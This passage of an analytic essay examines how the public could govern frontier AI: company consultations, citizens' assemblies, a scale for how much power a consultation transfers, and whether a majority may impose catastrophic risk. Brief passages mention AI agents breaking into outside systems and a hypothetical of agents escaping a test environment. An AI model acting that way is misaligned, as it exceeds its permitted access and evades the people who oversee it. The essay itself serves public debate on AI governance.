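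The organisers' choices also shaped the result. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in trials other people had submitted confused, off-topic statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone then moderated the statements, leaving 275. One that it removed would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI, a proposal about deployment rather than behaviour. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, so the cut-off had no democratic meaning.

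Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two documents shared about half their ideas, though the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well in mathematics and language, and people found them equally helpful, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed slightly less social bias. This is fair evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed them.

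Anthropic had not promised to use the result, but it later trained a publicly available model on one of the clauses, according to Ovadya and colleagues. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its Claude models. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself, and that Claude's users had no part in it.

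### Grants, forums and interviews

In 2023, OpenAI paid other people to develop methods of consultation. *Democratic inputs to AI*, which launched the programme, gave example questions, such as when an AI system should criticise public figures, and said that "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions." OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied and that ten received $100,000 each.

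Several teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This is a serious problem for one-time decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, but matters little for rules that a company can revise. The people some teams recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most teams had great difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. One team in the Philippines found that speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

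One team produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccines. But in every session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI said it would set up a team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, writes that it never led to anything close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

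Meta, the owner of Facebook, came closest to a conventional citizens' assembly. In 2022 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It held two more of these Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. They covered what chatbots should tell users about themselves, how they should handle cultural differences and how long they should keep data. Landemore treats the forums as proof that large groups can deliberate across borders, though Meta was free to use the participants' considered opinions as it wished.

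The largest exercise was a set of interviews that Anthropic ran over one week in December 2025. It invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did so in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had already taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

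The most common hope, at 19 percent, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Unreliable answers were the most common worry, at 27 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22 percent. About 15 percent raised weak laws or a lack of democratic oversight, and 7 percent raised the risk of extinction or of losing control of AI. Anthropic says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude. But this would be hard for anyone to check, because the participants didn't choose between options and the company didn't say in advance how it would act on any particular answer.

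### People who use AI and people who only live with its effects

All 80,508 people already used Claude and, as Anthropic acknowledges, had found it useful enough to keep using. Someone who lost a job to AI and refuses to use it would not have been invited, nor would the patients of the Kenyan hospital unless they had an account. About 23,000 interviews came from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, though sub-Saharan Africa has roughly three times as many people.

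A later survey shows how much this matters. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who never used AI. About 6 percent of Americans used it every day both at work and at home. These heavy users worried less than other people about every harm listed, and were markedly less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71 percent of the whole sample.

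Consulting only users would therefore have given roughly the right answer about whether the government should be involved, but a misleading one about whether to slow down. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ask users whether to release a model, because the people who gain most from a release are the easiest to reach through the product.

The YouGov survey included non-users but not everyone affected, since it covered only Americans who answer questionnaires online. Just 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, a lower share than for any other institution listed.

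### What a poll leaves undecided

By autumn 2026, polls suggested that most Americans wanted much more caution about AI than they were getting. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

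Polls showing support for a pause do not establish that a referendum on one would pass. In the YouGov survey, only 27 percent of Americans chose slowing AI development as one of the three best ways to make sure that it served humanity, while 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, since companies' AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. The questions also differed, and a person can favour a pause when a pollster suggests one but still rank it below liability. The Wall Street Journal's question also combined two things, and someone might want to stop a data centre because of its noise or electricity use.

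Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge particular proposals. For example, Congress can't tell from 63 percent support for a pause how long the pause should last, which models it should cover or what should happen if China doesn't join.

More fundamentally, no rule makes an outcome depend on a poll. A voter in a referendum on pausing AI would pass Arrhenius's test of influence, because her vote would decide the result if the others split evenly. A poll respondent fails it, because the company and the government can do what they like whatever she and everyone else say. A politician who fears losing the next election may well act on a poll, but in that case the voters' power comes from the election.

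Polls do have one advantage over the companies' consultations, because pollsters choose respondents who together resemble the whole population. The companies can't dismiss the result as the view of a few activists. The surveys are probably better evidence of what Americans would accept than anything the companies have collected from their users.

### How much power each exercise transferred

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how far a company or government has handed a decision to a democratic process:

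- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** A public process informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- **Level 2:** The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it on grounds it set out beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The decision binds the company.
- **Level 4:** The company commits itself in advance to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition arises.
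- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also control when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums on AI at Level 1. Their definitions give similar results for the other exercises:

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults who had read about and discussed generative AI | Rules for a chatbot | 1 |
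| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they recruited | Methods of consultation, tested mostly on rules for AI behaviour | 1 at most |
| Meta's forums on AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | How chatbots should treat users and their data | 1 |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and fears about AI | 0, since participants made no joint decision |
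| Opinion polls, 2025 and 2026 | Samples of Americans | Regulation, pauses and trust | 0, for the same reason |

A company can move a consultation up the scale without changing who takes part. Collective Constitutional AI could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had published in advance its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and it would have reached Level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt those principles.

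Meta has given more power than this to an outside body, though not a democratic one. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts may stay on Meta's platforms, which Ovadya and colleagues count as a Level 4 transfer of power. But the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's representative process had no power, though the company could presumably combine the two if it wanted to.

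The scale doesn't specify which decisions should go to the public, but Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, for better or worse, when those people can't reasonably avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. One possible example they give is the safety standards a model must meet before release. Releasing a model capable of serious cyberattacks would meet all three conditions, since a hospital can't opt out of being a target.

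They also warn against giving a process binding power before it is good enough. Participants might be badly informed, or a campaign might manipulate them, and the company would then have to carry out a poor decision. The company would also need a legal way to bind itself, because otherwise a new board could cancel the promise as soon as it became expensive.

The levels measure how much power a company gives away, not who receives it. If the thousand Americans had gained a binding vote on releasing Claude, the exercise would have reached Level 3 even though only Americans took part. A binding decision by Americans might be no better for the Kenyan patients than the company's own decision.

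### Landemore's plan for a worldwide consultation

A citizens' assembly, like the one Dryzek and his colleagues proposed for genome editing, has members chosen by lot and balanced to resemble a population. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes, which governments and other organisations have used to inform their decisions. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed using random selection for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, before most of the companies' consultations took place.

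In August 2026 Landemore published a more urgent plan. She would still prefer to begin with face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, but she thinks there may not be time. AI companies can reach people much faster, since ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. She therefore suggests that the companies' chatbots ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it.

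The consultation, the first of three tiers, would produce a draft constitution for AI within a few months, with separate results for each region so that real disagreements stayed visible. In the second tier, people would deliberate online with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and could correct or replace parts of the draft. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which Landemore suggests the United Nations convene. The global assembly could ratify the text, amend it or start again.

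Landemore acknowledges that a document produced by her fastest tier would have limited legitimacy, because it would be based on the answers of a few chatbots' users, who may not represent humanity. Even if nobody used more than one of the three services, the services would together reach only about 3 billion people, well under half the world's population.

She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without declaring those constitutions void. The comparison works fairly well for a statement of principles, because a later assembly can rewrite it, but not for irreversible actions a company takes under the first version.

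Landemore also admits that AI systems would not summarise the answers neutrally. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, a study of public attitudes in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society on earth. The answers also tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. If such a model condensed a billion answers into one draft, it might lose the differences the consultation was meant to find.

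The developer would also control the model that summarized people's views of developers. Landemore suggests having several models exchange arguments and keep a record of the positions considered and dropped. This would make errors easier to spot, but she concedes that a few companies would still control all the models. Her later tiers, in which people read and revise the text themselves, are a better safeguard. As a simple further check, human readers could code a random sample of the answers and compare their results with the models' summary.

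The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can directly enforce, but which campaigners cite and governments face some consequences for violating. This kind of arrangement is Level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale. She expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. But somebody would have to impose those penalties, and the countries with the most chips have the least to fear from them.

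Other campaigners put more weight on local meetings. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) sets out several options. In one, a network of partners would hold local discussions on a common plan. In another, a body would pay existing assemblies to consider AI, so a climate assembly might examine AI's environmental effects. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be part of international AI governance. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises its report, which warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless affected people have a meaningful role in shaping it.

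With a permanent assembly, organisers might not have to start afresh each time. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that a global citizens' assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject.

### An assembly to help slow the race

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital affairs minister, proposed that a global assembly do more than write principles. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed publicly that AI development should slow down and promised outside evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies still can't slow down, because each fears that a rival will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

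They compare this to what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave.

Suppose each of two developers gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 1 if it races, whatever the other does. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing down and 1 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above one third. Neither developer has to be forced to slow down if each is confident enough that the other will.

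Landemore and Tang say that this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. If the companies hire the evaluators and write the standards, the evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

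The argument depends on everyone really preferring the stag. If racing while the other developer slows down were worth 4 instead of 1, each would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, and no witness could change that. The American government seems to see things this way. Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." (SI stands for superintelligence.)

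Even in a true stag hunt, people chosen at random can't tell whether a company is secretly training a more powerful model, so they would have to rely on evaluators. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments. An assembly could still help by setting the standards that evaluators apply, since neither Washington nor Beijing would accept standards written by the other, and both have reason to distrust standards written by the companies. The assembly would have real power over a release only if governments agreed to bar the sale of any model that failed its standards.

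### Judging risks without diagnosing them

This division of work follows a broader argument in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), a blog post that separates several tasks people tend to group together as AI governance. Assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it should bear for those values. No technical qualification gives anyone special authority over these questions, and an assembly can take its time over them. The post gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose members turned a national emissions target into detailed proposals while arguing about who should carry the burden.

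A citizens' assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an AI emergency, for instance whether they may shut down a model that hospitals depend on. Afterwards, it could review whether the officials and the company involved kept within those limits. It would be too slow to choose the emergency response itself, and assemblies are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. If AI agents escape from a test environment, specialists have to find the cause within hours or days, and sharing the details widely could help other attackers.

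If this were applied to a model release, an assembly would set the level of danger the model must stay below, evaluators would test the model, and an assembly would later examine whether the company had behaved as it should. Companies currently set this level themselves when they write their safety policies. Letting the public set it seems reasonable, because how much risk hospitals should bear so that others can have a better model isn't a technical question.

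Values and facts are harder to separate than this suggests. Suppose an assembly decides that a model may go on sale if the yearly chance of its causing a major disaster is below 1 in 10,000. The developer's experts estimate 1 in 100,000, and its critics estimate 1 in 1,000. The limit permits the release under the developer's estimate but not under the critics', so whoever chooses between the estimates effectively decides whether the model goes on sale.

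An assembly could partly address this problem by also deciding who bears the burden of proof. It might rule that a model stays off the market if any qualified evaluator puts the risk above the limit, or only if most of them do. That is a judgement about how cautious to be, so it belongs with the other value judgements. Members would still need to understand how unreliable such estimates are, and their decision would depend heavily on which experts they heard, and therefore on who invited those experts.

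Reviewing past conduct is perhaps the most practical task to start with. The facts are largely known by then, the assembly needs no power to delay a release, and a critical verdict could embarrass a company or prompt a change in the law. But the review comes too late if the release has already done irreversible harm.

### A one in six million chance

Selection by lot seems to solve a persistent problem for the all-affected principle, which is how to include the whole world without asking everyone to vote on everything. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's roughly 6 billion adults, nobody would have to measure anyone's stake, and a farmer in Bolivia would have the same chance of a seat as an American senator.

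That chance would be only 1 in 6 million, but a single vote in an electorate of 6 billion also has very little influence. If nobody can predict how opinion will divide on a proposal, so that every split is equally likely, one person's vote has about a 1 in 6 billion chance of deciding a worldwide referendum. Under the same assumption, a member of the assembly has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Multiplying this by the 1 in 6 million chance of becoming a member also gives about 1 in 6 billion.

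Before the draw, then, a lottery gives people as much power as a vote would, but afterwards a thousand people have a great deal and everyone else has none. A person who wasn't chosen fails Arrhenius's test of influence, because the result can't depend on her preference under any circumstances, and she can't vote the members out at the next election. But the members can spend weeks studying a question that few voters would study for an hour. This may well lead to better decisions, but it would be misleading to tell the other 6 billion people that they had taken part.

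A small assembly can also leave out small populations. About 0.7 percent of the world's people live in Kenya, so a simple random draw of 100 people would include no Kenyans about half the time. A draw of 1,000 would include about seven. Organisers can reserve places for each region, but they must then decide which differences between people matter. A group such as translators or hospital patients could still go unrepresented.

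Because a lottery doesn't account for stakes, it also has the main weakness of equal votes. In the earlier example, sixty people gained a little from a proposal and forty lost a lot. An assembly that resembled this population would start with the same majority in favour. The forty would have to win over about ten of the others, though they could explain their losses face to face, which a ballot doesn't allow. The British jury on embryo editing instead admitted only people with experience of genetic conditions.

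The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. A citizens' assembly disbands after a few weekends, while a trade union, patients' association or political party is still there when a company breaks its promise. People can also join these organizations without being selected by lottery. The Sámi Council, none of whose members were randomly chosen, got a balloon flight suspended.

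A citizens' assembly can make a recommendation and leave the final decision to a binding referendum, as Ireland's did on abortion. In 2017 its 99 randomly chosen members, chaired by a judge, recommended that the constitution should no longer ban abortion in most cases, and about two-thirds of voters agreed the next year. The assembly had time to work through the evidence, and the referendum gave every citizen a share in the decision. Landemore's plan includes referendums for the same reason, but each government would have to agree to hold one. Kenya could convene its own assembly on frontier AI and hold a referendum on its recommendations, but an American company could ignore the result outside Kenya.

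## Can a vote authorise a catastrophic risk to everyone?

Suppose Kenyans and everyone else in the world could vote on whether to release a frontier model, and the company had to obey the result. The model would probably speed up medical research a great deal, but it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Of the world's roughly 6 billion adults, 60 percent vote to release it. Everyone affected has had a say except children and people not yet born, so the all-affected principle seems satisfied. Yet the 2.4 billion adults who voted against release will face the risk to their lives anyway.

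### Consent and a share in the decision

A patient who refuses an operation is in a much stronger position than a voter, who has only a share in the decision and can be outvoted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that, under the rule of informed consent, a doctor may not carry out a substantial procedure on a competent adult without her agreement, even if many experts recommend it and other people would benefit. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, can refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. A patient has this veto over any number of doctors even if she knows little about medicine.

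Suppose ten patients share a ward and nine want to try an experimental gas, which may cure them but has a 1 percent chance of killing anyone who breathes it. A vote of nine to one would not entitle the hospital to release the gas. The doctors would have to move the tenth patient first or not use it. When a technology puts the whole world at risk, there is nowhere to move people who refuse, so either one person's refusal stops the project or some people face the risk without agreeing to it.

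Voting on a proposal doesn't mean agreeing to it, since many people vote to stop it. But this doesn't give people a veto over everything that might harm them. Many decisions that affect a patient's health are not hers to make. As the encyclopedia points out, someone who needs an organ has no right to the next one if others are ahead of her on the waiting list. A frontier release is like the waiting list because nobody can decide it separately for each person. It is also like operating on a patient without her consent, because it might kill someone who refused.

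### Saunders's limit on what a group may do

Saunders thinks we should ask what a group may do before we ask who belongs to it. In *Defining the demos*, he holds that a group may run its own affairs for mutual benefit but may not harm outsiders. If so, the group's membership is arbitrary as far as democracy is concerned. Democracy doesn't require the group to admit more voters unless it can't avoid injuring people.

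Under the all-affected principle, the company wronged the Kenyan hospital's patients by leaving them out of its decision. On Saunders's view, it wronged them by endangering them, and would have even if every American had voted for the release. His view also avoids much of the boundary problem, because we don't need to define the demos to know that a town shouldn't poison the river for people downstream.

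However, a worldwide electorate has no outsiders except future people, so a ban on harming outsiders would not protect the 2.4 billion who lost the vote. The condition of mutual benefit might protect them, if it means that a project must be good for every member. Christiano, whose idea of a common world Miller borrows, offers a limit that applies inside the group. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* argues that democracy has authority because an equal say treats people publicly as equals, and that the same principle supports individual rights and so limits what a majority may do. This principle would presumably rule out a vote to test a dangerous model on one minority. It less clearly rules out a risk everyone shares, because such a risk singles nobody out.

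How Saunders's limit applies when harm is only possible is also unclear. A release with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe will probably injure nobody. Judging the company only by whether the catastrophe happens would not help it choose, because it has to decide beforehand. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, her choice was right under a rule based only on what actually happened, but few people would accept that conclusion.

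On the other hand, if every possible harm counts as a harm, hardly anything is allowed, since anyone who drives through a town puts its residents at some risk. A threshold, such as one in a million, would avoid both results, but Hansson takes an objection to thresholds from Nozick. People who think that stealing a pin violates someone's rights don't set a minimum size for a harm, so their theory gives them no way to choose a minimum probability, and they would have to justify one on other grounds.

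### How large a risk is tolerable?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-pending decision on whether to release its model GPT-5. Nobody can reliably estimate an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe, billions of lives are at stake, and OpenAI, unlike the driver, had not asked the people it might endanger. He concludes that OpenAI had even more reason for restraint than the driver.

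One weakness of the comparison is that a powerful AI model may do vastly more good than a taxi that arrives five minutes early. The fact that no such catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 is poor evidence that the risk was acceptable, since a release with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would end without one 99 times out of 100.

Häggström sees a precedent in the first nuclear test, which went ahead in July 1945 after physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946 they called further work on the subject "highly desirable", so some doubt apparently remained after the test.

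No activity is free of risk, and Häggström would not object to a release whose chance of ending civilisation was one in a number with 30 zeros. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 8,000, which he considers a great many for a single product. One conservative estimate is that 10,000 trillion people might live in future, and including them raises the expected number to 10 billion. He doesn't rest his case on these figures, because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The figure of 8,000 is also only an average, since the release would kill either everyone or no one.

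The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but puts it far below the current risk, which he thinks is well above 10 percent. He accepts that others may dispute this estimate, but argues that before a release, developers should have to show that the risk is small.

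He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release had an independent 2 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 percent (0.98^35).

People differ in their Faust parameters, the highest risks they would accept, and a majority vote would in effect impose the middle one on everybody. Suppose the parameters of five people are zero, one in a million, one in 10,000, 2 percent and 10 percent. A risk of one in 10,000 would pass by three votes to two, although one opponent would accept no risk and the other would accept only a risk a hundredth as large.

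Häggström argues that informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect many people, such as OpenAI's. If everyone had a veto, he says, no such project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. He also cites Hansson's objection that anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

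In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without at least "consent from a solid majority of the world's population". Majority approval is consent only in a loose sense. It would be a great improvement on a decision by one company, but it doesn't explain why the minority should have to accept a risk they refused.

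### When one person may put another at risk

Hansson bases his answer on a right not to have other people expose us to risk, rather than on votes, and asks what could override that right. Like Häggström, he rejects a veto for everyone, which he thinks would create "a society of stalemates". People could stop each other from driving in town or heating their houses with coal. Even using an electrical appliance carries a small risk of fire, as Endörfer (2025) notes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*.

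Hansson thinks adding up harms and benefits isn't enough. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. A vote wouldn't remove the unfairness, even if all 10,000 neighbours outvoted him.

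Hansson argues that if we could expose someone to a risk only when she gained more from it than she risked, nearly all traffic would stop, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for her. So in developing his own rule, he considers whole systems rather than single acts. Drivers gain from a system that lets others drive too. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when two people each live near a factory that makes something the other uses.

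A system like this could still give one class safe lives and another class dangerous work that left it barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires the system to be fair. Under his final rule, someone may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

Accepting the risks of traffic doesn't commit us to accepting every risk a majority accepts. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, insurers can compensate many victims, and a country can change its speed limit later. But hardly anyone could expose an AI company to a risk like the one it imposes on them. Endörfer asks what we owe people who suffer severe harm from activities that benefit society, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

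Hansson also reports the thresholds below which people commonly propose ignoring a risk of death. Most are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and few are above one in 10,000. Aaronson's 2 percent is 200 times one in 10,000. The comparison is rough because these thresholds concern scattered deaths in a population, but it is hard to see why a risk would be more acceptable if everyone would die at once.

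Hansson calls his rule preliminary. To apply it, somebody would have to judge whether a system was fair and whether each person gained from it. A farmer in Bolivia who might get better medicine from AI, but no share of the profits, could reasonably disagree with the AI company on both questions.

### What would count as strong public buy-in?

In October 2025, scientists and public figures including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed a call to ban superintelligence (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). The call was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public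 buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

Because both conditions have to hold, even a unanimous public vote could not authorise superintelligence that scientists considered unsafe. The proposal is therefore partly a limit on what anyone may do, like Saunders's, and partly a demand for public support. "Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, but the signatories don't specify a percentage, a procedure or which public they mean. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing left out much the same details when they called for a broad societal consensus.

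Which public has to agree matters a great deal. If 70 percent of Americans supported superintelligence, those supporters would make up about 3 percent of the world's population. Worldwide support could reach 60 percent even if everyone in Africa was opposed, provided about three-quarters of people elsewhere were in favour. Requiring a majority in every country would prevent this, but would give every country, however small, a veto.

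The institute's own publicity blurs the difference between the American public and humanity. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable and added, "We did". The poll released with the statement covered only the United States.

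"Buy-in" also describes an attitude rather than a decision, so a company might try to create it by advertising. The signatories are concerned about a danger to all humanity, so the best fit would be a worldwide vote, held after scientists had explained what they agreed on, rather than a popular majority in one country.

### People who die while others wait

Withholding a technology can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could lead to cures for all diseases and treatments for ageing.

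In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone immediately. If the chance of that is *x*, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which Bostrom gets by assuming that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. In his fuller models, safety improves over time and it is often best to delay, usually by less than ten years. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

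He also counts only people alive today. Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom concedes that he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as correct all things considered.

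Even so, the harm of waiting is too large to dismiss. A one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8,000, about the number who now die every 68 minutes. A 2 percent chance has an expected toll of 160 million, about the number who die in a little over two and a half years. A release with that 2 percent risk would save more lives on average than it would take if it brought forward the end of nearly all death by three years, though no single model is likely to do that much.

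Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. This matters because a heart patient decides only about her own operation, while a launch exposes everyone to the risk, including people in good health. Suppose success would add 20 years to each person's life and failure would kill everyone immediately. Someone with 2 years left would live longer on average if the risk of failure were below 91 percent, but for someone with 60 years left it would have to be below 25 percent. A 50 percent risk would raise the first person's life expectancy from 2 years to 11 and cut the second person's from 60 years to 40.

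Medicine already accepts some deaths rather than override consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical drug that would help many people but can't be developed because no one will volunteer for the risky trial. Hospitals don't force people to take part. The harm of withholding a treatment is a strong reason to let dying patients try it if it endangers only them, but a much weaker reason to let them, or a majority, accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

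### Who would vote for a ban?

Saunders's view seems to favour restraint, because a company that never releases a model leaves patients no worse off than they were. But a government ban stops a willing developer from dealing with patients who want its product. Somebody also has to decide which systems the ban covers and punish those who ignore it. If one country's parliament imposes the ban, that country's voters decide for patients everywhere. If governments negotiate a treaty, the states with leading AI companies will probably have the most influence over it.

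The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public support a condition for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says in Hardin's press release that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. However, the prohibition would work as a ban until both conditions were met.

The rule in force at the start matters. If any change needs 60 percent support and the world is evenly divided, superintelligence will stay legal if it is legal now and stay banned if it is already banned. Requiring strong support doesn't settle which starting point is right. The best argument for starting with a prohibition is that people can lift it if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Lifting it would still come too late for the people who died in the meantime.

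### Risks that a majority may not approve

The views place different risks beyond a majority's power:

| View | What a majority may not approve |
|---|---|
| Individual consent | Any risk that even one exposed person refuses, including ordinary traffic |
| Saunders | Harm to outsiders, though it is unclear how likely the harm must be |
| Hansson | Any risk outside a fair system that works to each exposed person's advantage |
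| Häggström | At least any serious risk to humanity without a solid worldwide majority; he doesn't say how large a risk such a majority could approve |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable |
| Bostrom's simplest model | Nothing, because votes play no part in it; a launch shortens the average life only if the risk is above 97 percent |

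Hansson's test seems the most defensible, because it requires anyone who imposes a risk to justify it to the person who bears it. Majorities could still settle a good deal, such as speed limits and perhaps the release of a model with a very remote chance of disaster, if people share the benefits fairly. A several percent chance of killing everyone could pass only if the gains were as large as Bostrom supposes and reached everyone, which developers are nowhere near able to show. Someone with 60 healthy years ahead of her could reasonably refuse such a risk, however many people had voted to take it.

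## Should permission to deploy be decided separately from who gets a voice?

Most releases carry much smaller risks than that, and a vote might reasonably settle some of them. The result can still depend on who votes. In an invented example, an AI company's home country has 100 voters, and 55 of them want the company to release its new model worldwide. The model would also affect 100 people abroad, and 35 of them want it released. The release passes by 55 to 45 if only the home country votes, but fails by 110 to 90 if all 200 people vote.

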